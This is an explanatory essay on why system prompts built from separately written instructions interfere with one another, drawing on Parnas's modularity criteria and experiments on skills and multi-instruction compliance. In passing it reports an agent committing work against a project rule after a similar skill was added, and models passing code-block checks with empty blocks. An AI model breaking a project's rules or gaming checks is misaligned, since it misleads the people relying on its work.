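# Why natural-language prompts are hard to make modular and consistent across developers and tasks

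## What a deployed prompt contains and what modularity would require

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Many companies build products on such models without training their own. They pay for access to a general-purpose model and control it with instructions in ordinary language, such as "keep answers short" or "never give medical advice". The *prompt* is all the text the model receives before it answers. The *system prompt* is the part that the product's developer places before every conversation. *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a prompt as a program when it is part of software and runs on inputs that change from user to user.

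Developers would like to split prompts into modules, as programmers have long done with large programs, because several people often maintain one prompt and because much of it (a tone guide, a safety policy, the description of a tool) looks like something another product could use too. A *prompt module* is any piece of a prompt that is written or maintained separately. A prompt is *modular* if people can write, test, change and reuse its pieces separately without changing what the other pieces do. Prompts are hard to split up in this way, partly because of how software puts them together.

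### How software assembles a prompt

A person who types a question into a product supplies only the last few lines of what the model receives. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists the rest for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on a programmer's own machine. OpenAI's server puts a system message first. The tool definitions come next and describe functions the model can ask the software to run, such as a command line or a web search. They are followed by general instructions for the agent, which OpenAI writes separately for particular models. Codex then adds a message about which files the agent may change and when it must ask permission. Next, it adds any standing instructions the user has saved in a settings file and instructions it gathers from several other places, with the more specific ones later. A note then gives the current folder. The user's request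 comes last, which in Bolin's example is "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md".

The prompt keeps growing after that. When the model calls a tool, Codex runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. When the user sends a new message, Codex also includes the whole earlier conversation. Some tools come from outside suppliers, whose servers can change the list of tools during a conversation.

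Coding agents also read instruction files that programmers keep alongside their code. The best-known format is a plain text file called AGENTS.md, which has no required fields. According to the format's site, *AGENTS.md*, more than 60,000 open-source projects use one. A large project can put one in every subfolder, and OpenAI's main repository had 88 at the time of the site's count. If the files conflict, the one closest to the code being edited takes precedence under the format's rules, unless the user has asked for something else in the chat.

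With skill files, the developer does not fully settle in advance which instructions the prompt will contain. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task. Under the Agent Skills integration guide, the software at first puts only the skill's name and a short description into the prompt, which takes roughly 50 to 100 tokens per skill. The model loads the full text if it judges the skill relevant. In an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a user's request leads Claude to open the instructions for handling PDF files, then a second file about forms, before starting the task.

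A prompt may also contain documents that software has retrieved. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the software finds documents relevant to the question and supplies them to the model (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The product's developer may not have written any of them.

Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template that joins some of these pieces for Claude. The template opens with a sentence about the available tools, followed by formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the developer's system prompt, and further tool settings. Developers who think their system prompt comes first are therefore mistaken. The tool definitions that precede it also contain instructions, since Anthropic advises developers to write at least three or four sentences for each tool, including when the model should and should not use it.

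### One sequence of tokens

All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of *tokens*. A token is a word or part of a word, which the software represents as an integer. OpenAI (2025) documents the format for its gpt-oss models. In one example, a continuous string contains, in order, the model's identity and the date, an instruction to use a friendly tone, the definitions of weather functions, and a user's question about the weather in San Francisco. It ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Other markers show where each message starts and whether it comes from the system, the developer, the user or a tool. (What most developers call the system prompt is, in this format, the developer message.) These markers are also tokens, and the one that opens a message is number 200006 in the vocabulary. They label the text and give the model a basis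 for ranking it, but they do not isolate the messages from one another.

Nothing in the network's basic design makes it follow the labelled text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says of a model that has completed only the first stage of training, "A base model does not answer you. It continues you." Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good responses to sample instructions. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), this step updates all of the model's parameters, the numerical weights it has learned, and makes it more likely to predict text that follows instructions. In preference tuning, the next stage, people choose between pairs of answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. A further stage rewards the model when a program confirms its result, for instance that a mathematical answer is right or that code passes its tests.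 The model learns a strong tendency to comply, but it does not look up rules and execute them as an interpreter does, and its training leaves uncertain how it will respond to a combination of instructions unlike those it was trained on.

Attention is the mechanism that connects one part of the prompt with another. The network scores how relevant other tokens are to the one it is processing and takes more information from those with higher scores. In Türkoğlu's example, "river" a few words away helps to settle which kind of "bank" a sentence is about. Many attention heads do this side by side, each with its own scores. In the basic design of a text-generating model, every token can draw on all the tokens before it. The standard formula converts the scores *s* into shares that add up to one:

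share of token *i* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in view. A sentence that somebody adds to the system prompt therefore puts new terms into the sum for everything after it, the answer included, even if the sentence concerns an unrelated matter. The effect may well be too small to alter a single word. What the arithmetic takes away is any guarantee that it will be.

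In the last step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. One different word early on can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. Even then, the same prompt can produce different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions can change the result (adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting it gives 0), and the number of requests a server handles together can change that order.

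Developers cannot choose the temperature on several recent models. Anthropic returns an error for any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature among the settings that can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that a prompt works, and developers need repeated runs to measure how often an instruction succeeds.

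### What a module is in software

To be modular, prompts would have to meet the standard in Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). The paper lists three expected benefits of modular programming: separate groups could work with little need to communicate, one module could change drastically without changes to the others, and a reader could study the system one module at a time. Whether a program provides these benefits depends on how the programmers divide it into modules.

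Parnas divided the same small program into modules in two ways. The program takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. In one version, each processing step has its own module. These modules share tables in memory, so packing the characters differently means changing every module. In the other version, only one module depends on the storage format. The rest of the program has to call that module to get, say, the third character of the second word in line five, so the module's programmer can change the format without telling anyone. Parnas called this *information hiding*. Each module hides a design decision behind an interface that reveals as little as possible about its inner workings. The interface also has rules of use, and a call that breaks them "traps", which means it triggers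 an error-handling routine.

Combining everything in a prompt into one sequence does not by itself prevent the prompt from being modular. Parnas pointed out that the two versions of the program might be identical once assembled into machine code. Modules exist in the form that people write and change, and need not be visible in the form that runs. But programming languages have fixed rules about how one piece of code can affect another, so the storage module returns the same character whatever the sorting module looks like inside. No such rules govern how one paragraph of English in a prompt affects another. The model has the full wording of the tone guide in its input when it applies the refund policy, and the developer has no interface to substitute for that wording.

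Skills come closest to an exception, since their text stays out of the prompt until the model loads it. Once loaded, the text is in the same sequence as everything else. Some products run a skill in a separate session that returns only a summary, which keeps the skill's text out of the main conversation.

Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, trace the problem one step further back, to the lack of a precise description of what each part should do and how to check that it has done it. Their example is the question "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?", which could mean Venice in Italy or California, Paris in France or Texas, and a journey by plane or car. They argue that in many cases the writer can fix this kind of ambiguity by adding the missing detail. That seems right for a single instruction, but two instructions can each be clear and still be impossible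 to follow together.

### A travel assistant written by four teams

Take an invented travel company whose assistant answers questions about flights and hotels. Four teams each write a section of its system prompt.

| Team | Short name | Instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | length limit | Keep every answer under 100 words. |
| Product | three-options rule | When a traveller asks for a flight or a hotel, offer three options with prices. |
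| Legal | refund-terms rule | Whenever an answer gives a price, state the cancellation and refund terms for that booking. |
| Brand | first-name rule | Address the traveller by first name in every answer. |
| Brand | warm-tone rule | Write in a warm, upbeat tone. |
| Safety | personal-data rule | Never include personal data, names included, in an answer. |
| Safety | travel-warning rule | If an official travel warning covers the destination, mention it before any booking details. |

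The prompt also contains a supplier's description of a flight-search tool, the fare conditions the software retrieves, and whatever the traveller types.

The first-name rule and the personal-data rule contradict each other, since no answer can both contain the traveller's name and leave it out. This is a *conflict*, a set of instructions that no single answer can fully satisfy. Each rule is reasonable on its own, so a team that saw only its own section would have no reason to worry.

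The length limit and the refund-terms rule compete for space, but they don't always conflict. An answer about one fare with simple terms can satisfy both. When a traveller asks for flights, the three-options rule also applies, which leaves about 33 words for each flight, including its price and terms. "Free cancellation until 3 May" fits in that space, but if the terms are a page of airline conditions, the three instructions conflict. Nobody can tell from the system prompt alone whether this will happen, because it depends on the question and on the fare conditions that the software retrieves.

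### Four tests of a modular prompt

Parnas's criteria translate into four tests that a modular prompt would pass.

*Isolation* means that editing one part of a prompt leaves the effects of the others alone. If the brand team changes "warm, upbeat" to "playful", travel warnings and refund terms should still appear as often, and as correctly, as before. If they don't, the cause is *interference*, a change in how a model carries out one instruction because of another instruction in the same prompt. The wording can change, since sampling varies it anyway and a new tone is supposed to affect how the refund terms sound. The legal team therefore has to decide beforehand what it needs to stay the same, and the specifications that Stoica and colleagues ask for would state this.

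The next requirement is *composition*, meaning that parts which work separately also work together. The legal team might test its section alone and find the refund terms in every answer, and the product team might test its own and find every answer under 100 words, but neither team would know whether the combined prompt does both. The combined prompt can fail because two instructions conflict, as the first-name rule and the personal-data rule do, so no model could follow both. It can also fail because the model doesn't follow instructions that are compatible, such as the length limit and the refund terms for one simple fare. Anyone measuring composition needs to distinguish these causes.

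A part has *portability* if it also works in another developer's prompt, for another task or with another model. The company might copy its safety section into an assistant that fills in expense reports, where an instruction never to include names would spoil every form. It might also keep the prompt and replace the model. In *Software engineering of prompts*, Reiter contrasts prompts with Python or Java programs, which should give the same results wherever and whenever they run, and doubts that developers can build prompts out of reusable blocks. The "prompt libraries" Reiter has seen are mostly collections of templates. This is one practitioner's impression, but OpenAI also ships separate Codex instructions for particular models, which suggests that prompts don't transfer fully between models.

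*Error reporting*, the counterpart of Parnas's traps, means that the system signals when parts are incompatible. Today's software does this for form. Anthropic rejects a request with an error if a developer's example of a tool's input does not match the tool's declared format, and Agent Skills recommends logging a warning when two skills have the same name. Neither check covers what the instructions mean. A formal description of the desired output that appears only in the prompt influences the gpt-oss models, but they may not follow it, so OpenAI tells developers who need a guarantee to enforce the format with separate code during generation. If the software trims a skill's instructions from a long conversation to save space, the agent continues without them and no error appears. The travel assistant's first-name rule and personal-data rule are both well-formed English sentences, so a request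 containing both is accepted without an error.

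## How editing one part of a prompt changes what another part does

Prompt writers usually separate modules with headings such as "Refund policy" and "Tone", or with tags around each section. Unlike a boundary between two functions in a program, a heading is just more text. Training data contain many documents in which the lines under a heading concern its topic, so a model tends to process a prompt the same way, and a clear heading may well help. But the other sections remain in the model's input. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, call a heading "a statistical hint, not a scope boundary". They add that the missing boundary doesn't prove that any particular product suffers from interference, which has to be measured.

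### A measure of leakage

Lin and Liu define leakage between modules in a way that a developer can apply to a running product. Pick a module *i* whose work produces a score. Make an edit *e* to another module *j* that is not meant to affect that score, and run both versions of the prompt on the same inputs. Leakage is the mean paired change:

Δᵢ(*e*) = average over inputs *x* of [ *sᵢ*(*x*, edited prompt) − *sᵢ*(*x*, original prompt) ]

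They count it as detected when the 95% confidence interval for Δ excludes zero. In the travel assistant, the edit could be the brand team's change from "warm, upbeat" to "playful", and the score could be the share of answers that state the refund terms correctly. Comparing the same questions before and after the edit keeps differences in their difficulty from affecting the result. But because Δ is an average, opposite changes can cancel out. If the edit makes refund terms more reliable for flights and less reliable for hotels, Δ can stay near zero.

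Lin and Liu tried this on career-ops, an open-source agent that rates job advertisements against a candidate's background. Its behaviour comes from 18 text files of instructions. They ran it on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tracked one rating, from 1 to 5, for how well the candidate's CV matches the job. They tested 4 versions of the prompt, running each version 3 times on each of 12 job descriptions, for a total of 144 trials.

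| Version | Edit | Mean rating | Change (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | 2.72 | |
| More volume | An unrelated 200-line module for evaluating recipes | 2.69 | −0.03 (−0.19 to 0.11) |
| New content | A "Professional Chef" entry, with a note on culinary jobs, in the shared rules file | 2.89 | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.31) |
| New format | Different heading levels, emoji markers and section order in the other modules | 2.64 | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.08) |

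The chef entry raised the rating for 8 of the 12 jobs, although none of the 12 was related to cooking. The average change was 0.63 times the standard deviation of the changes (*d* = 0.63). Neither the recipe module nor the new format had a detectable effect, although format matters a great deal in some other settings. The agent's recommendation didn't change for any job. Lin and Liu argue that the changes in the ratings still matter when other software ranks or averages them, and that testing only the final decisions would miss them.

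This evidence is thin because it comes from one agent, one model and twelve job descriptions, and the whole shift is six rating points across 36 ratings. An effect size of 0.63 on twelve pairs gives *t* = 0.63 × √12 ≈ 2.18, just short of the 2.20 required for significance at the 5% level in an ordinary paired *t*-test, even before correcting for testing three edits. Lin and Liu announce further tests with such a correction but give no results for them.

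The edit was also more closely related to the CV rating than it sounds. The chef entry went into a table that the agent uses to recognise types of job, and Lin and Liu chose the rating as their main measure because it depends most directly on that table. In ordinary code, adding a row for chefs would not change the result for any other job, so the shift, if it is real, is a failure of isolation, but between a table and a rating that depends on it. The 200 lines about recipes had nothing to do with the rating, so they are a better test of whether any addition disturbs everything else, and there was no sign that they did.

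### Related text interferes more than unrelated text

Two larger experiments from October 2026 used skills to compare these cases directly. In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) wrote 16 pairs of skills. Both skills in a pair did the same job, such as writing the message that accompanies a code change. Each skill had one worked example and six rules that a program could check. The seven models they tested ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When a skill was alone in the prompt, the models followed 93 to 99% of its rules. Adding a second skill for a different job changed nothing, but adding one for the same job reduced the share of rules followed to 61 or 62%.

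Each pair contained one contradiction, so some loss was unavoidable. But the compliance rate also fell by 28 to 35 points on rules the models could always follow. For example, one skill required a line beginning "Why:" and the other a line beginning "Rollback:", and a message can include both. The models usually wrote one skill's format in full and dropped the other's.

The worked examples, each of which showed an output that followed only one of the skills, caused much of this. On six of the models, one skill completely displaced the other in 45 to 78% of outputs. Without the examples, this fell to 7 to 41%. When only one skill kept its example, the output usually followed that skill over the other. The examples did more than the rules themselves to displace a colleague's instructions, though a module's author may think of an example as a harmless illustration of the rules. Even without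 the examples or any interacting rules, four of the six models followed all of both skills' remaining rules 24 to 33 percentage points less often than the single-skill results predicted.

Real skills show a weaker version of the same pattern. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 312 pairs of skills from public code repositories in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Adding a similar skill lowered the share of runs that used the original skill by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill. The share of the original skill's main requirements that the agent met also fell by 2.6 points, or by 5.6 points counting only requirements that the similar skill lacked. When the added skill was unrelated, the share of main requirements met stayed about the same.

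Most of this loss came from runs in which the agent never used the original skill, so it largely reflects which module the agent chose, rather than interference between modules once both were in the prompt. That choice can still affect whether the agent follows a project's rules. One project's skill for saving progress notes forbade the agent to commit its work to the project's version history. After Yan and colleagues added a similar skill, the agent used that one instead and committed the work, though the task counted as completed either way.

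Facts in a prompt interfere with one another much as rules do. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 labels, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same label. Telling the models to forget the earlier updates improved accuracy by less than ten points at 100 updates. Lin and Liu take this as a reason to expect earlier modules to degrade later ones.

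That extends the result beyond what the experiment tested, because the competing values all belong to the same label. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separated the possible causes of error. Of 333 errors by the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were old values of the variable in question. The model almost never gave values of other variables, and it had almost no trouble with equally long prompts without updates.

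The softmax formula for attention helps explain the pattern. If the current value's score exceeds that of each of *k* old values by a margin *g*, the old values together get *k* × exp(−*g*) times as much attention as the current one. With a margin of 3, it takes 21 old values to outweigh the current one, because each gets only a twentieth as much attention. Guo and colleagues analyse a simplified one-layer network of this kind, in which the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. In two real models, they found that the internal state still contained the current value when the answer was wrong, so the models had selected the wrong version of the information rather than lost it.

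Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, and newer models handle the simple form of this task much better. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) repeated the test on 39 models. Average accuracy on the latest value still fell from 94% with 3 values per label to 3% with 300, but Claude 4.5 Opus recalled the latest value almost as well as the first. In a test by Guo and colleagues with 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model got all 36 right. Newer models still make errors when the changes depend on one another. On logs of 2,048 such operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18. Both got all 40 right when they received the final state directly.

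This suggests that a long section on an unrelated subject is less of a concern for the travel company than a second tone guide or a retrieved document containing last year's refund policy.

### Modules that pass alone and fail together

Testing each module carefully before combining them may not catch the problems that related modules can cause, since the skills in *One Skill Takes Over* did well alone. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives a more extreme case, though its "skills" are not text. Each is a block of 20 learned vectors that the experimenters place in the model's input while keeping the model's weights fixed. One block makes the model move the first digit of a number to the end, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits in pairs, which turns that result into 66747328.

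Nearly all the blocks worked when used alone. With two blocks in one prompt, average accuracy was at most 7.6% on every model. When each block ran in a separate call and the second received the first's result, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. Two calls also give the model more computation and a written intermediate result, so interference between the blocks may not explain the whole gap.

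In a more direct test of modularity, the experimenters trained some blocks alongside particular partners, and median accuracy on the combinations reached 98.0% and 95.3% on two models. They then replaced the partners with separately trained blocks for the same operations. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but accuracy on the combinations fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. By contrast, the programmer of Parnas's storage module could rewrite its internals without telling anyone.

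The experimenters also described a set of edits to simple records as written procedures with worked examples, and these did better than the learned blocks. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, came within ten points of its accuracy with two separate calls on 17 of 29 pairs. Ten pairs still interfered, including all six in which the order of the steps changes the result. These are small models, and the collapse of the learned blocks is a poor guide to how English instructions will behave in a large one. The written pairs are a closer comparison, and they show that procedures that work alone can fail in combination.

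*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) examines interference between two different kinds of instruction, format rules and the task itself. When the prompt contained one arithmetic problem, adding a format rule lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and from 87.8% to 84.4% and 94.4% to 83.3% for the two other models. The paper's most striking result, a fall from 93% to 27% for o4-mini, compares one problem without a rule to three problems with one. The 27% is also odd because o4-mini scored 53.7% with five problems and a rule.

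Format rules also lowered scores by 6 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions, but barely lowered them on trivia. Some of the multiple-choice loss may come from the scoring. If a reply lacked the phrase "The answer is", the program took the first capital letter from A to D as the answer. One of the fifteen types of format rule required the whole reply to be in capitals, so the program could have taken a letter from an ordinary word. A loss of several points seems plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

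Interference in the other direction, from the task to the format rule, is easier to see in Mittal's examples. One prompt asked for a more sophisticated version of a sentence, with no commas in the response, and then added an arithmetic problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 rewrote the sentence without commas but used two in the arithmetic. Mittal examined 187 cases in which a model solved the added task but broke a format rule it had followed when that task was absent. In the largest group, 55 cases, the model followed the rule in the original task but not in the added one. The program counts this as a failure, although a human reader could easily think the comma rule applied only to the rewriting. Someone who writes "your response" in a prompt module has a particular response in mind, and when another module adds to that response, it becomes unclear whether the rule covers the addition.

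### How the number of tests grows

Testing modules separately doesn't settle how they behave together, so a careful team would test combinations. A set of *n* modules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of modules roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The travel assistant's seven instructions make 21 pairs, which is manageable. Lin and Liu give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent with more than 10,000 community-written skills. Exactly 10,000 skills would make 49,995,000 pairs, and one more skill would add 10,000. Yan and colleagues spent about $5,550 on their 312 pairs, or roughly $18 each. At that price, testing the whole library would cost nearly $900 million, and the tests would have to be repeated for each new model.

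Checking pairs of instructions is not enough either, because the travel assistant's length limit, three-options rule and refund-terms rule can conflict as a set even when any two of them are compatible. Checking every group of three among ten thousand skills would take about 167 billion checks.

Nobody loads 10,000 skills at once, and a team only needs to test the combinations it ships. Lin and Liu suggest testing a sample of pairs, chosen either at random or with more weight on those likely to cause trouble. The results on skills suggest starting with pairs of modules that do the same job. Yan and colleagues estimate that nearly one in four skills installed in public projects is installed alongside another that does the same job. These pairs take some work to find, because similar descriptions are a poor guide to whether two skills do the same thing. None of the four open-source agent systems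 that Lin and Liu examined had any regression tests for interactions between modules.

### What isolation inside the model would take

A developer would need far fewer of these tests if the model could keep modules separate. The basic tool for this is an *attention mask*, which sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the corresponding attention weights become zero. A model provider could use a mask to stop the tokens of the tone guide from attending to those of the refund policy, and vice versa.

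*Seeing the Options* (2026) describes a working version for a narrower problem, in which a model picks one candidate from a list. Each candidate's tokens can draw on the opening instructions and on their own line, but not on the other candidates, so changing one candidate leaves the model's final internal states for the others exactly the same. An attention mask alone wasn't enough to do this, because 24 of the 32 layers in the model, Qwen3.5, don't use standard attention. They carry information forward from token to token, and so from one candidate to the next. Isolating the candidates in every layer without retraining also lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, mostly because the model had never seen input in that form.

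Instructions are harder to isolate than candidates on a list. In *Seeing the Options*, the answer still draws on every candidate because it must choose between them. An answer that has to be warm *and* state the refund terms must likewise draw on both modules, which compete for attention in the same sum. Hiding one module from the answer would remove the competition, but it would also stop that module from affecting the answer directly. The module could still have some indirect influence. *CASE* (2026) describes a mask that prevents a model's final answer from attending to the instructions, but the instructions can still affect the answer through the reasoning the model writes in between.

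Researchers have also tried to change which part of a prompt wins instead of preventing the parts from competing. Guo and colleagues corrected most old-value errors without retraining by redirecting attention towards the current value, but this requires knowing which entry should win, and neither should when two skills are both meant to apply. Razmara and colleagues altered the internal activity of three small models to favour the losing skill. That skill then won in 38 to 49% of cases, but the models followed both skills in at most 13%.

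In June 2026, Lin and Liu left open whether model providers could offer isolated prompt segments. Developers can already keep two modules apart by running them in separate calls, as the two-call experiments did with digits. This works when one module can finish before the next begins. But the brand team's tone and the legal team's refund terms have to appear in the same sentences, so at some point a model has to read both.

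## What happens as instructions accumulate

A prompt can become less reliable as it grows even if its instructions don't affect one another at all. Suppose a model follows each of *k* instructions with probability *p*, and failing at one makes it neither more nor less likely to fail at another. It then follows all of them with probability

*P*(all) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pᵏ*

At *p* = 0.95, that is about 60% for ten instructions and 36% for twenty.

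| How often the model follows each instruction | All of 5 | All of 7 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 48% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 70% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 93% | 90% | 82% |

The *follow rate*, the share of individual instructions that an answer satisfies, stays the same within each row. The *joint success rate*, the share of answers that satisfy every instruction, falls. If the travel assistant had seven compatible instructions, each followed 95% of the time, every team that tested its own rule in isolation would find it working well, but three in ten answers to the combined prompt would break at least one rule. To reach 90% joint success with twenty instructions, the model would have to follow each of them about 99.5% of the time.

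### Ten instructions that fit together

IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following, puts only one to three instructions in each prompt, which is too few to show much of this. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* and *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) both extended it to ten. For the second paper, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues took 216 of IFEval's writing tasks, such as a blog post about getting a good night's sleep, and added instructions that a program can check, such as "exactly 2 bullet points" or "at least 400 words". They mapped the conflicts between 15 types of instruction and combined only compatible ones, so a perfect model could have scored 100%. The ten models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

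| Model | Follow rate, 1 instruction | Follow rate, 10 instructions | Joint success, 10 instructions | Product rule's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 98% | 78% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 92% | 39% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 2% | 6% |

The last column is the tenth power of the follow rate with ten instructions, and it is within five points of the measured joint success. The follow rate with one instruction would give a much worse prediction, since GPT-4o's 94% implies joint success of 54%, more than twice the measured rate. Harada and colleagues predicted joint success at ten instructions for six models. Their average error was 34 points when they used each instruction's success rate alone in the prompt, and 2 points when they used success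 rates from prompts that also had ten instructions.

As a prompt grows, the model follows each instruction somewhat less often, and the chance that it follows all of them falls faster because the individual rates multiply. For GPT-4o, a nine-point drop in the follow rate lowered joint success by more than thirty points. IFEval scores do little to predict this decline, and GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B both score about 84% on that benchmark.

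Harada and colleagues ran a similar test on code, with up to six style rules, and the models followed one of the rules far less often when all six applied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines to at most 79 characters in 97% of programs when that was the only rule, but in 2% when all six applied. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. Harada and colleagues don't identify a cause, but it may be another rule that required the file to include the MIT License. The license is a long legal notice that the model would have to break into short lines.

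The joint scores are consistent with a clash between two particular rules. If five of the six rules are drawn at random, a third of the prompts will lack one rule from any given pair, and Claude's joint success rate with five rules was 29%. With all six, every prompt contains both rules, and the rate was 1%. GPT-4o's rate with the same six rules was 68%, so they were compatible. The generated code passed its functional tests about as often with six rules as with one, so a team that checked only whether the code worked would have missed the problem.

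A team can also miss much of the decline by grading answers with a *judge model*, a language model used as a grader, instead of a program. With five instructions, joint success was 0.815 when graded by GPT-4o and 0.574 when graded by programs. With ten, it was 0.657 when graded by GPT-4o and 0.213 when graded by programs. A team relying on the judge would have seen a drop of 16 points, when the true drop was 36.

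### Up to twelve instructions, on newer models

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measures the decline more finely. It tests 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on combinations of 1 to 12 instructions drawn from 36 types, all checked by programs. One example asks for a short essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, contains no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program rejected combinations it could show were impossible, which removed about 98% of candidates with twelve instructions.

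Averaged over the models, the follow rate with *k* instructions fits a simple formula:

follow rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each added instruction reduces the follow rate to about 92% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted this formula on prompts with up to eight instructions, and its predictions for nine to twelve were off by 0.2 points on average. The joint success rate, the share of answers that follow every instruction, falls much faster. With eight instructions, models followed 40.7% of them but followed all eight in 5.7% of answers. GPT-5.5, the best model, fell below 50% joint success at seven instructions, and Claude Opus 4.7 did at six. Twelve of the fifteen models fell below 50% at three or fewer.

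These thresholds depend heavily on the choice of instructions, many of which are more like puzzles than like anything in a product's prompt. One demands an exact number of characters, and another sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. This is why the formula starts at 72%, while Harada and colleagues' better models started at around 95%. Over the whole test, models avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time but wrote an exact number of characters at most 15% of the time. Compliance fell twice as fast for instructions about the overall structure of a text as for instructions about particular words or letters. A rule to mention travel warnings probably has more in common with a required word than with an exact character count, but Vasileva left out rules about meaning and tone because a program couldn't check them.

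Models also passed some checks without fulfilling the instruction's purpose. In 82% of the answers that passed the check for including code blocks, the blocks were empty.

### Why joint success was higher than the product rule predicts

The product rule appears to fail on these averages. If a model had an independent 40.7% chance of following each instruction, it would follow all eight in about 0.08% of answers (0.407⁸). The measured rate is 5.7%, about 75 times higher.

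Much of the difference comes from averaging over unequal models. If one model has a follow rate of 80% and another has 0%, their average is 40%, and 0.4⁸ is 0.07%. But the better model satisfies all eight instructions in 0.8⁸ = 17% of answers, so the two models average more than 8%. Applying the product rule separately to each of Vasileva's 15 models and then averaging gives 1.5%, and three quarters of that comes from GPT-5.5.

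Instructions that differ in difficulty can have a similar effect, but only if easy ones tend to appear in the same prompts. If instructions were drawn independently, the prompts full of easy ones and the prompts full of hard ones would balance out exactly. But Vasileva's program rejected incompatible combinations, which can group some kinds of instruction together.

Failures also tend to occur together. An answer with the wrong number of sentences can fail several instructions that depend on the count. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro declined to attempt about half of the feasible prompts they failed, and a refusal breaks most of the instructions at once. A formatting slip that makes the checking program read the model's notes instead of its answer has the same effect. When failures cluster, more answers have none, so joint success is higher than it would be at the same follow rate without clustering.

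Vasileva calls the failures nearly independent because their average correlation within pairs is only 0.067, where 0 means no association and 1 means that two instructions always fail together. But eight instructions make 28 pairs, and under a standard statistical model of correlated trials (the beta-binomial), a correlation of 0.067 would raise the chance of following all eight from 0.08% to about 0.5%, a sixfold increase. The effect also appears within a single model. With six instructions, GPT-5.5 followed 85.8% of them, which implies a 40% chance of following all six if failures were independent, but it followed all six more than 50% of the time.

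Vasileva also compares joint success directly with what independence would predict, but the comparison is hard to interpret. Models beat the prediction by 26 points even with one instruction, when there is nothing to combine. The prediction seems to use success rates averaged over prompts of every size, which makes it too low for short prompts.

### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tested whether models could follow instructions better without changing them, using three models for each method. Asking the model to plan before writing didn't help. The follow rate declined at the same pace as in a control with the same token budget, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse.

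Asking the model to check and revise its own answer raised joint success by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 4.7.

Trying again helped more. If each attempt succeeds with probability *P* and the attempts are independent, at least one of *N* succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)^*N*, so a 20% chance becomes 67% after five tries. In Vasileva's test, five attempts raised joint success by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54. The models kept failing the same prompts, although the wording of the answers differed almost every time. A developer would also need a program that recognises a successful answer, which is much easier to write for a word limit than for a warm tone.

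Some of the decline with more instructions comes from models running out of tokens, a limit that developers can often raise. Most models had 4,096 tokens for their reasoning and answer combined. Raising that limit, with nothing else changed, moved the point at which DeepSeek V4 Pro's joint success fell below half from three instructions to five. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when its limit rose to 16,384 tokens.

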